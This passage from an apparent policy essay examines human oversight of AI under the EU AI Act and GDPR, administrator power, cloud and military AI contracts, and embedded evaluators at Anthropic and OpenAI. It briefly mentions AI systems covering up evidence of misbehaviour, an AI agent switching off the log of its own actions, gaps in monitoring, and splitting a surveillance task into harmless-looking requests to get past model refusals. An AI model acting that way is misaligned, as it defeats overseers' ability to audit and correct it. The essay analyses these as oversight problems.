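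Article 26, also on the European Commission's website, requires the clinic, as the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These resemble the conditions that Green found in earlier policies on meaningful oversight. Article 26 doesn't mention time, although a court or regulator could reasonably treat enough time as part of "support". It also lets deployers organise their own staff and resources, so it doesn't prevent the clinic from giving one nurse 300 refusals a day to review.

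The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. A second reviewer may add little if neither is careful. If two of Anthropic's testers had independently judged each dangerous command, both would still have missed about 75% of them (0.864²), and more if they tended to miss the same ones.

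The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum when it is disproportionate under EU or national law. In these fields, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border. Police may need to act before a second reviewer is available, but that would better justify an exception for emergencies than one for whole fields.

### A complete file and an untested reviewer

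Suppose two clinics use the same appointment system. At each clinic, the system handles 1,000 requests a month and wrongly refuses 20 patients. The nurse at the first clinic reverses 16 of these refusals, and the nurse at the second reverses one. Over a year, 48 patients at the first clinic and 228 at the second miss an urgent appointment.

Both clinics could give an inspector the same kinds of records: the nurse's name and training certificate, proof of the nurse's authority to overrule the system, a picture of the stop switch, and six months of logs. The logs would show more reversals at the first clinic, but the inspector couldn't tell from the number alone whether the second clinic's nurse was careless or its system made fewer wrong refusals.

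According to IAPP, some companies offer even less and assume that an organisational chart is enough. IAPP recommends evidence of the named reviewer, their authority to decide, what triggers an intervention, whom they should alert, and what happens when the system behaves abnormally. That would be an improvement because it would expose a clinic whose reviewer exists only on paper, but both nurses in the example could have all of this evidence.

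Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and a regulator might argue that oversight which catches one error in 20 doesn't meet that standard. The second clinic's supplier could fairly answer that Article 14 concerns the system's design and what it enables people to do, and that the first clinic achieved good results with the same design. The second clinic might say that it had assigned a trained nurse with full authority, as Article 26 requires. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that the reviewer must catch, so each organisation could meet its own duty while the patients remain unprotected.

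*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* argues that traditional compliance testing can't easily deal with requirements like these. An inspector can test a stop switch by pressing it, but to find out whether oversight works, they need cases with known answers, like the faulty letters planted in the doctors' queues.

Collecting real cases takes a lot of work. At the clinics in the example, 2% of requests end in a wrong refusal, so finding about 50 of them means examining 2,500 requests. At three minutes each, an independent doctor would need 125 hours. At the same speed, the nurse could review 50 planted requests from fictional patients in two and a half hours, though someone would also have to write them.

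Technical standards could require such a test. Prescribing a method would probably work better than setting a single pass mark, because missing a possible heart attack is much worse than missing a sore throat. The provider could publish its own trial results, and each deployer could repeat a smaller version of the test with its own staff. The standards are late, so there may still be time to include this requirement.

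Without such a requirement, a clinic has a reason not to test. Under Article 26, a deployer that has reason to think a system presents a risk, even when used as instructed, must stop using it and tell the authorities and the provider or distributor. A clinic may have to do this if it finds that its nurse catches one error in 20. Even a clinic that doesn't test must monitor the system as the provider's instructions describe, so those instructions are a good place to require planted cases. The provider may hesitate to add this requirement if competitors ask less of their customers.

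### Who inspects the system?

For most uses listed in Annex III, no outside body has to approve a system before it goes on sale. According to the amending regulation, biometric systems are currently the only listed use that involves outside assessment. The supplier of the appointment system would therefore assess its own compliance. Once the system is in use, a national authority can investigate, and the clinic must cooperate.

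The clinic must also report serious incidents, first to the provider and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities. It must tell patients that a high-risk AI system helps make decisions about them. This general notice gives a refused patient a reason to ask questions, but it won't show whether the nurse read their request.

An equality body that suspected discrimination against group B could request documents through the national authority, if it needed them for its work. The authority could obtain them from the supplier or the clinic. This route is valuable because patients in group B can't see the decisions made about one another, and because the clinic doesn't choose what the equality body sees.

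EU countries set the penalties, which may include fines and warnings. The European Commission's AI Office supervises some systems directly, mainly where the same company or group develops both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. The AI Office can make such a company pay up to 5% of its average daily income or worldwide turnover for each day it delays submitting to an investigation or correcting a fault. The office must publish its decisions. If the clinic's supplier were one of these companies, the AI Office would supervise the supplier, and the national authority would still supervise the clinic.

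Some rules for police go further and require approval from outside the team that runs the search. Police who use high-risk biometric identification to search recorded material for a suspect must ask a court, or an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review, for permission in advance or within 48 hours. The first identification of a potential suspect is exempt if it is based on objective facts linked to the offence. If permission is refused, police must stop and delete the personal data linked to the search. They must also document every use in the case file, show it to the authorities on request, and report annually on how they use these systems. Officers who typed "inv" into Flock's system faced no such requirements, and these rules wouldn't apply to a plate search in Europe either, because a licence plate isn't biometric data.

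### When does a person really make the decision?

The GDPR already covers the appointment system, whatever its class under the AI Act. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or significantly affects them. Refusing someone an urgent appointment probably meets that condition. IAPP's *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* lists the exceptions: contractual necessity, specific justifications in EU or national law, and explicit consent. Where an exception applies, people must still be able to obtain human intervention.

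Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a nurse clicks "confirm" on every refusal, the clinic could claim that a person made each decision. *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, from the British barristers' chambers Cloisters, notes a long-standing concern that such light-touch involvement might be enough to avoid the rule.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scored how likely people were to repay. Because banks decided whether to lend, SCHUFA could say that it had only supplied information. Under the ruling, both SCHUFA and the bank had to comply with Article 22.

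Verfassungsblog (2023) identifies two arguments in the judgment. The first relied on a finding by the German court that referred the case, which was that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The second was that people would lose protection if Article 22 did not apply to the agency. Anyone subject to an automated decision is entitled to meaningful information about the logic behind it.

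Cloisters reads the judgment broadly, as covering any automated information that significantly influences a decision. The facts of the case were narrower, because a poor score almost always determined the decision. A later court could find that a score had some influence on a bank but that the bank still made its own decision.

Both interpretations count against a nurse who confirms the appointment system's refusals without reading the requests. The harder case is a nurse who reads every request carefully and still agrees with the system 97% of the time because it is usually right. The agreement rate looks similar to the one in the SCHUFA case, but this nurse is making a real decision.

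The clinic could hide some of the system's recommendations to find out how much they sway its nurses. Suppose that over several months the system recommends refusing 200 requests with middling severity scores. The clinic randomly chooses 100 of these requests and shows them to the nurses without the recommendations.

| | Recommendation shown | Recommendation hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses who mostly follow the system | 95 of 100 refused | 60 of 100 refused |
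| Nurses who mostly decide for themselves | 95 of 100 refused | 93 of 100 refused |

The first group's decisions depend heavily on the recommendation, and a court might well treat them as automated. The second group would have reached nearly the same decisions without it. A court would not have to accept this test, which shows only whether the nurses think independently. To check whether they are right, the clinic still needs cases with known answers.

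The results would also help a patient who wants to challenge a refusal. Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to contest, trace and limit what an AI agent does, and they found that few documented deployments reliably allow all three. A right to human intervention gives the patient a second decision, but a nurse in the first group, who sees the system's refusal before reading the request, will probably repeat it.

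## Who can hold the owner of the controls to its promises?

Someone at the clinic has an administrator account, which can expand the assistant's permissions, let letters skip the approval queue and turn off logging. The manager decides how to use it, so the controls that restrain Dr Osei and the assistant barely restrain the manager. The company that supplies the assistant has similar power over the clinic, because it can change the software in an update.

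Tamper-evident logs solve only part of this problem. If the manager rewrites last month's entries, the fingerprint held by the partner hospital will expose the change. But if the manager turns off clinician approval starting tomorrow, the log will stay intact and accurately record letters that no clinician has read.

### Splitting the administrator's power

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principles include separation of privilege: a lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because one person's mistake or breach of trust is not enough to open it. At the clinic, a technician could propose each change to the permissions, the privacy officer could approve it, and a third person could run the server that keeps the log.

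Software can also split a key so that nobody holds all of it. Suppose the key that authorises changes is the number 7. Under a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the clinic picks a random number, say 5. It then calculates 7 + 5*x* for keyholder number *x* and keeps only the remainder after division by 11.

| Keyholder | *x* | 7 + 5*x* | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 1 | 12 | 1 |
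| Privacy officer | 2 | 17 | 6 |
| Partner hospital | 3 | 22 | 0 |

Any two keyholders can recover the key. For example, the manager and the privacy officer can see that the value rises by 5 at each step, so at *x* = 0 it must be 1 − 5 = −4, which is the same as 7 in arithmetic that wraps around at 11. One share alone gives no information about the key, because it fits every possible key from 0 to 10 equally well. Real systems use far larger numbers.

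Splitting the key into shares doesn't help if one keyholder can dismiss another. The manager and the privacy officer together hold enough shares to make a change, and the privacy officer may not feel free to refuse. The clinic would do better to issue only two shares and give one to the hospital, at least for changes that weaken a protection for patients. It would also need a way to act when nobody at the hospital answers, such as an emergency change that expires after 24 hours and triggers an immediate alert to the hospital.

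Some administrators may be AI agents. An agent that maintains the clinic's servers could switch off the log of its own actions. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, warned that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, so companies should treat the tools they use to observe them as critical to security. The same month, it reported that one of its employees and someone from Redwood Research had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring after three weeks of testing.

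The clinic could also publish its exceptions. For example, it could post a notice that the manager has allowed cardiology referrals to go out without approval from 3 January until 3 March. Patients and referring hospitals could then object. An attacker could also use the notice to find the gap, so the clinic might delay publishing some details. But the owner still decides what to publish, and can later publish less, as Flock did when it removed names and plates from its network audits.

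Staff often know about unpublished exceptions. A whistleblower channel lets them report these, provided that the report reaches someone the manager can't fire and that the law or a contract protects the whistleblower.

### What Microsoft could see of Unit 8200's files

Microsoft's standard terms forbid customers from using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. The journalists relied on leaked company documents and sources inside Microsoft and Israeli intelligence.

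Microsoft had examined its work for the Israeli military months earlier. In May 2025 it said it had found no evidence that the military had used its cloud or AI products to harm people in Gaza, but acknowledged that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers. After the Guardian's report, it hired an outside law firm, Covington & Burling, to conduct a new review.

On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including that the Israeli defence ministry used storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Microsoft then disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including specific storage and AI services, but kept other contracts, such as those for cybersecurity.

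The reviewers used Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and emails, without opening the customer's files. This restraint protects other customers too, since a clinic that keeps patients' records on Azure wouldn't want Microsoft's staff reading them to check for misuse. But a cloud company has also promised the people in a customer's recordings freedom from mass surveillance, and it can't check that promise thoroughly without breaking its promise of privacy to the customer.

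A supplier can still use records it already holds to justify questioning a customer. An intelligence agency that buys an unusually large amount of storage, along with tools that transcribe and translate speech, is probably using them for more than routine tasks such as archiving its own emails. Microsoft had some of this information before August but looked at it again only in response to a leak and public pressure. In November it added an option to its internal reporting portal for employees to raise concerns about how customers might use its technology.

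Withdrawing a service also comes late. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Microsoft could stop supplying the project, but it couldn't undo the surveillance or delete the copies.

### Contract terms, safeguards and refusals in military AI

Anthropic's dispute with the US defence department began over contract wording. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused to drop them on 26 February 2026. The department replied that it had no interest in either use, but that a supplier shouldn't set the limits on military operations.

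The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can also cut a firm off from other military suppliers. Anthropic sued, and on 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. But on 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a designation made under a different law while it considered the case. Both interim rulings concerned the penalties, and neither decided how far a supplier may restrict a government's use of its product.

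OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the order against Anthropic. OpenAI said it also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, but it relied on a different mix of controls.

| Control | OpenAI's arrangement | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Contract wording | All lawful purposes, with limits tied to existing law and policy; after criticism, an added ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans | The government changes a policy or interprets "lawful" or "intentional" broadly |
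| Technical safeguards | The models run in the cloud, OpenAI controls the safety filters, and its security-cleared staff are involved | The filters misjudge a request, or staff see too little of the operation |
| Model refusals | The government won't force OpenAI to make a model do what it refuses, as Altman reportedly told staff | Each request looks harmless, or a later version of the model complies |

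Anthropic's proposed exceptions were stronger as written because they didn't depend on what the law allowed. They would still have been hard to enforce on classified networks, where the customer controls what the supplier can see. OpenAI's cloud arrangement gives the company more control over the software, but only partly supports its limit on weapons. The arrangement prevents the model from running inside a drone with no connection, but the model could still send a list of targets to weapons over a network.

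Refusals are the least reliable of these, because individually harmless steps can add up to a breach. An analyst could ask a model to match two lists of addresses, then to rank the results, then to summarise each person's travel, with nothing in the requests to show that they served a surveillance programme.

Techdirt, a technology news site, argues that the debate about contract language hides a larger problem. It quotes a partial transcript, reviewed by CNBC, of a staff meeting where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees who might approve of one military strike and object to another, "You don't get to weigh in on that." Techdirt objects that this leaves operational decisions to Hegseth, who had just tried to punish a company for setting limits.

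Altman's position has a reasonable basis, since voters can remove a government but not a software supplier. It is also compatible with firm limits if the supplier and the government agree on them beforehand. But someone still has to decide whether a particular operation crosses a limit, and the government holds most of the evidence and can threaten the supplier's other business. An independent inspector or a court with access to classified records would be better placed to decide than either party.

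### Palantir and the purpose behind the search

Anthropic's models first reached classified US networks through a partnership with Palantir, a company that sells data-analysis software to armies, police forces, immigration agencies and hospitals. Palantir has long argued that its software protects civil liberties. Customers can restrict access to particular records or fields, require users to state a purpose before seeing the data, and log what each user does.

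These controls help against misuse, such as an officer looking up a former partner. Palantir says the customer owns the data and decides how to use it, so its software enforces the customer's rules.

Its critics object mainly to those rules. In April 2025 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agreed to pay Palantir about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system to help it choose people to deport and track their departures. In January 2026, 404 Media reported that another Palantir tool showed immigration officers potential targets on a map, using addresses from sources including the federal health department.

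If an officer with the right role uses such a map for an authorised operation, gives the true purpose and leaves a complete log entry, the system has worked exactly as Palantir promises. But a patient who gave that address to get medical care may consider the use a betrayal. Access controls can keep officers within the purpose of deportation, but the agency chose that purpose, and its auditors won't report it as a breach. For the same reason, no one inside the police department challenged the school residency searches in Buford.

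Palantir can reply, as the defence department did, that elected governments and courts should decide which purposes are legitimate. This is a good argument against letting a software company secretly overrule them, but a weaker one for the company having no responsibility, because Palantir already chooses its customers and has declined to work with the Chinese government. People who object to a purpose also need to know it exists before they can ask a court or legislature to stop it, and they can't learn that from an agency's internal audit log.

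### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI developers face the same problem with promises about their own models, because the company that might break a promise also runs the tests and keeps the results. In September 2026 Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and Altman made a similar pledge. The first arrangements followed in October and November.

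Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors, so it gives evaluators the information and lets them publish reasoned conclusions. In *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, Сизов (2026) reports the terms for the six METR staff and says Anthropic compares them to the inspectors regulators place inside large banks.

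OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares their assignments, and two of the assessors have also published details. In the table, a checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training.

| Assessor | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, six staff | Company laptops, offices and internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk teams | METR's own reports, with redactions in set categories and no veto |
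| Apollo Research at OpenAI, six staff for four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records, and conversations with researchers | Two reports; OpenAI can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, test runs and monitoring records from one large training run | Its own findings, subject to redaction of confidential information |
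| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | A handful of models, their unedited reasoning, and selected tests of alignment | Its own report, but no results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Findings as the work progresses, written mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that OpenAI hasn't met Altman's pledge of employee-level access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* likewise calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can send only staff whom OpenAI approves, and OpenAI decides whether to grant any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined, so readers will at least know what it couldn't examine.

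Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model but can't tell the public what it finds. This is a large gap, because companies use their newest models internally before anyone else can, so a serious problem may appear there first. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also appeal to the committee if it disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions.

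According to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This prevents a false rumour from becoming a published finding, but it also makes Apollo a poor channel for whistleblowers, since an employee who reports a hidden exception may have no document to prove it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

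### What METR found, and what Anthropic removed

METR's first large report from inside Anthropic, which appeared on 5 November, estimates how much faster the company is improving its models now that AI does some of the research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on it, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

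The access revealed details that outsiders couldn't have found. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.

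METR also disagreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic didn't prevent METR from publishing this, which is some evidence of METR's editorial independence.

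Readers can't check most of the reasoning, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Anthropic's October announcement had limited redactions to narrow categories, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. But the assessment had begun in August, under terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information.

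An assessor can still judge redactions without revealing what they cover. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report in March, METR (2026) asked how much each of five redactions covered, whether the stated reason was sound, whether the redaction balanced the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether it affected any disagreement between METR and Anthropic. Four were labelled as protecting intellectual property, a label METR considered appropriate. Such a review shows readers whether a redaction looks honest, but other experts still can't examine the redacted evidence and reach a different conclusion.

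Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee on business and technology, asked Anthropic for the full report. The company's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on 4 December because the material was commercially sensitive. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) asked the same day for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Byrne's second request is harder to refuse for the reason White gave. Publication would give the information to competitors, but confidential disclosure would not, unless someone on the committee leaked it. Anthropic may reasonably worry about a leak, but it could still let a few members or their technical advisers read the report in a secure room. Otherwise, the company alone decides who can test the evidence about it.

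### Who pays the assessors, and who must listen to them?

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR needed mostly to analyse data. METR reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it doesn't depend on fees from the companies it assesses. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI either, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment.

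Other arrangements are closer to ordinary business. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Anthropic's other assessors include Accenture, a consulting company that helps businesses and governments adopt AI. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. This gives Accenture more to lose from a damaging report than a nonprofit funded by donors would have. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

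Social ties, as well as money, can bias an assessor. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not, and quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. But few people understand AI models well enough to assess them, and many of these people know one another, so an equally strict rule would exclude much of the available expertise. The companies could at least draw assessors from several organisations with different funders and social circles.

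Gyges's more serious objection is that METR has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The comparison with bank inspectors fails here because an inspector works for a regulator that can order the bank to change its conduct, whereas METR can publish a criticism and wait for a response. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, its own earlier account, states that METR never intended to claim it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Companies can also still turn an assessor away. In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model for testing by a leading British AI safety institute, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026).

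Publication puts some pressure on a company, because a company that ignores a public warning will find it harder to plead ignorance after an accident. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the assessments may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. A company could tie its decisions to the findings by promising in advance to pause a training run, or withhold a model, if the assessor reached a specified conclusion.

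Such a promise requires a conclusion that people can test. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) considers it premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and wants companies to publish the evidence. If that is right, redactions do more damage here than in a financial audit. An investor who can't see a company's invoices can still rely on accounting rules tested over decades, but a reader of METR's report has to trust the judgement of a small team using new methods.

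The clinic's promises are much easier to test, so the clinic could immediately give an outside reviewer the power to enforce them. The partner hospital could plant faulty letters, compare the logs and suspend the assistant's login if the doctors caught too few errors. Only the hospital could lift the suspension. The manager could still cancel the agreement. To discourage this, the agreement could require the hospital to tell patients and referring doctors if the clinic cancelled.
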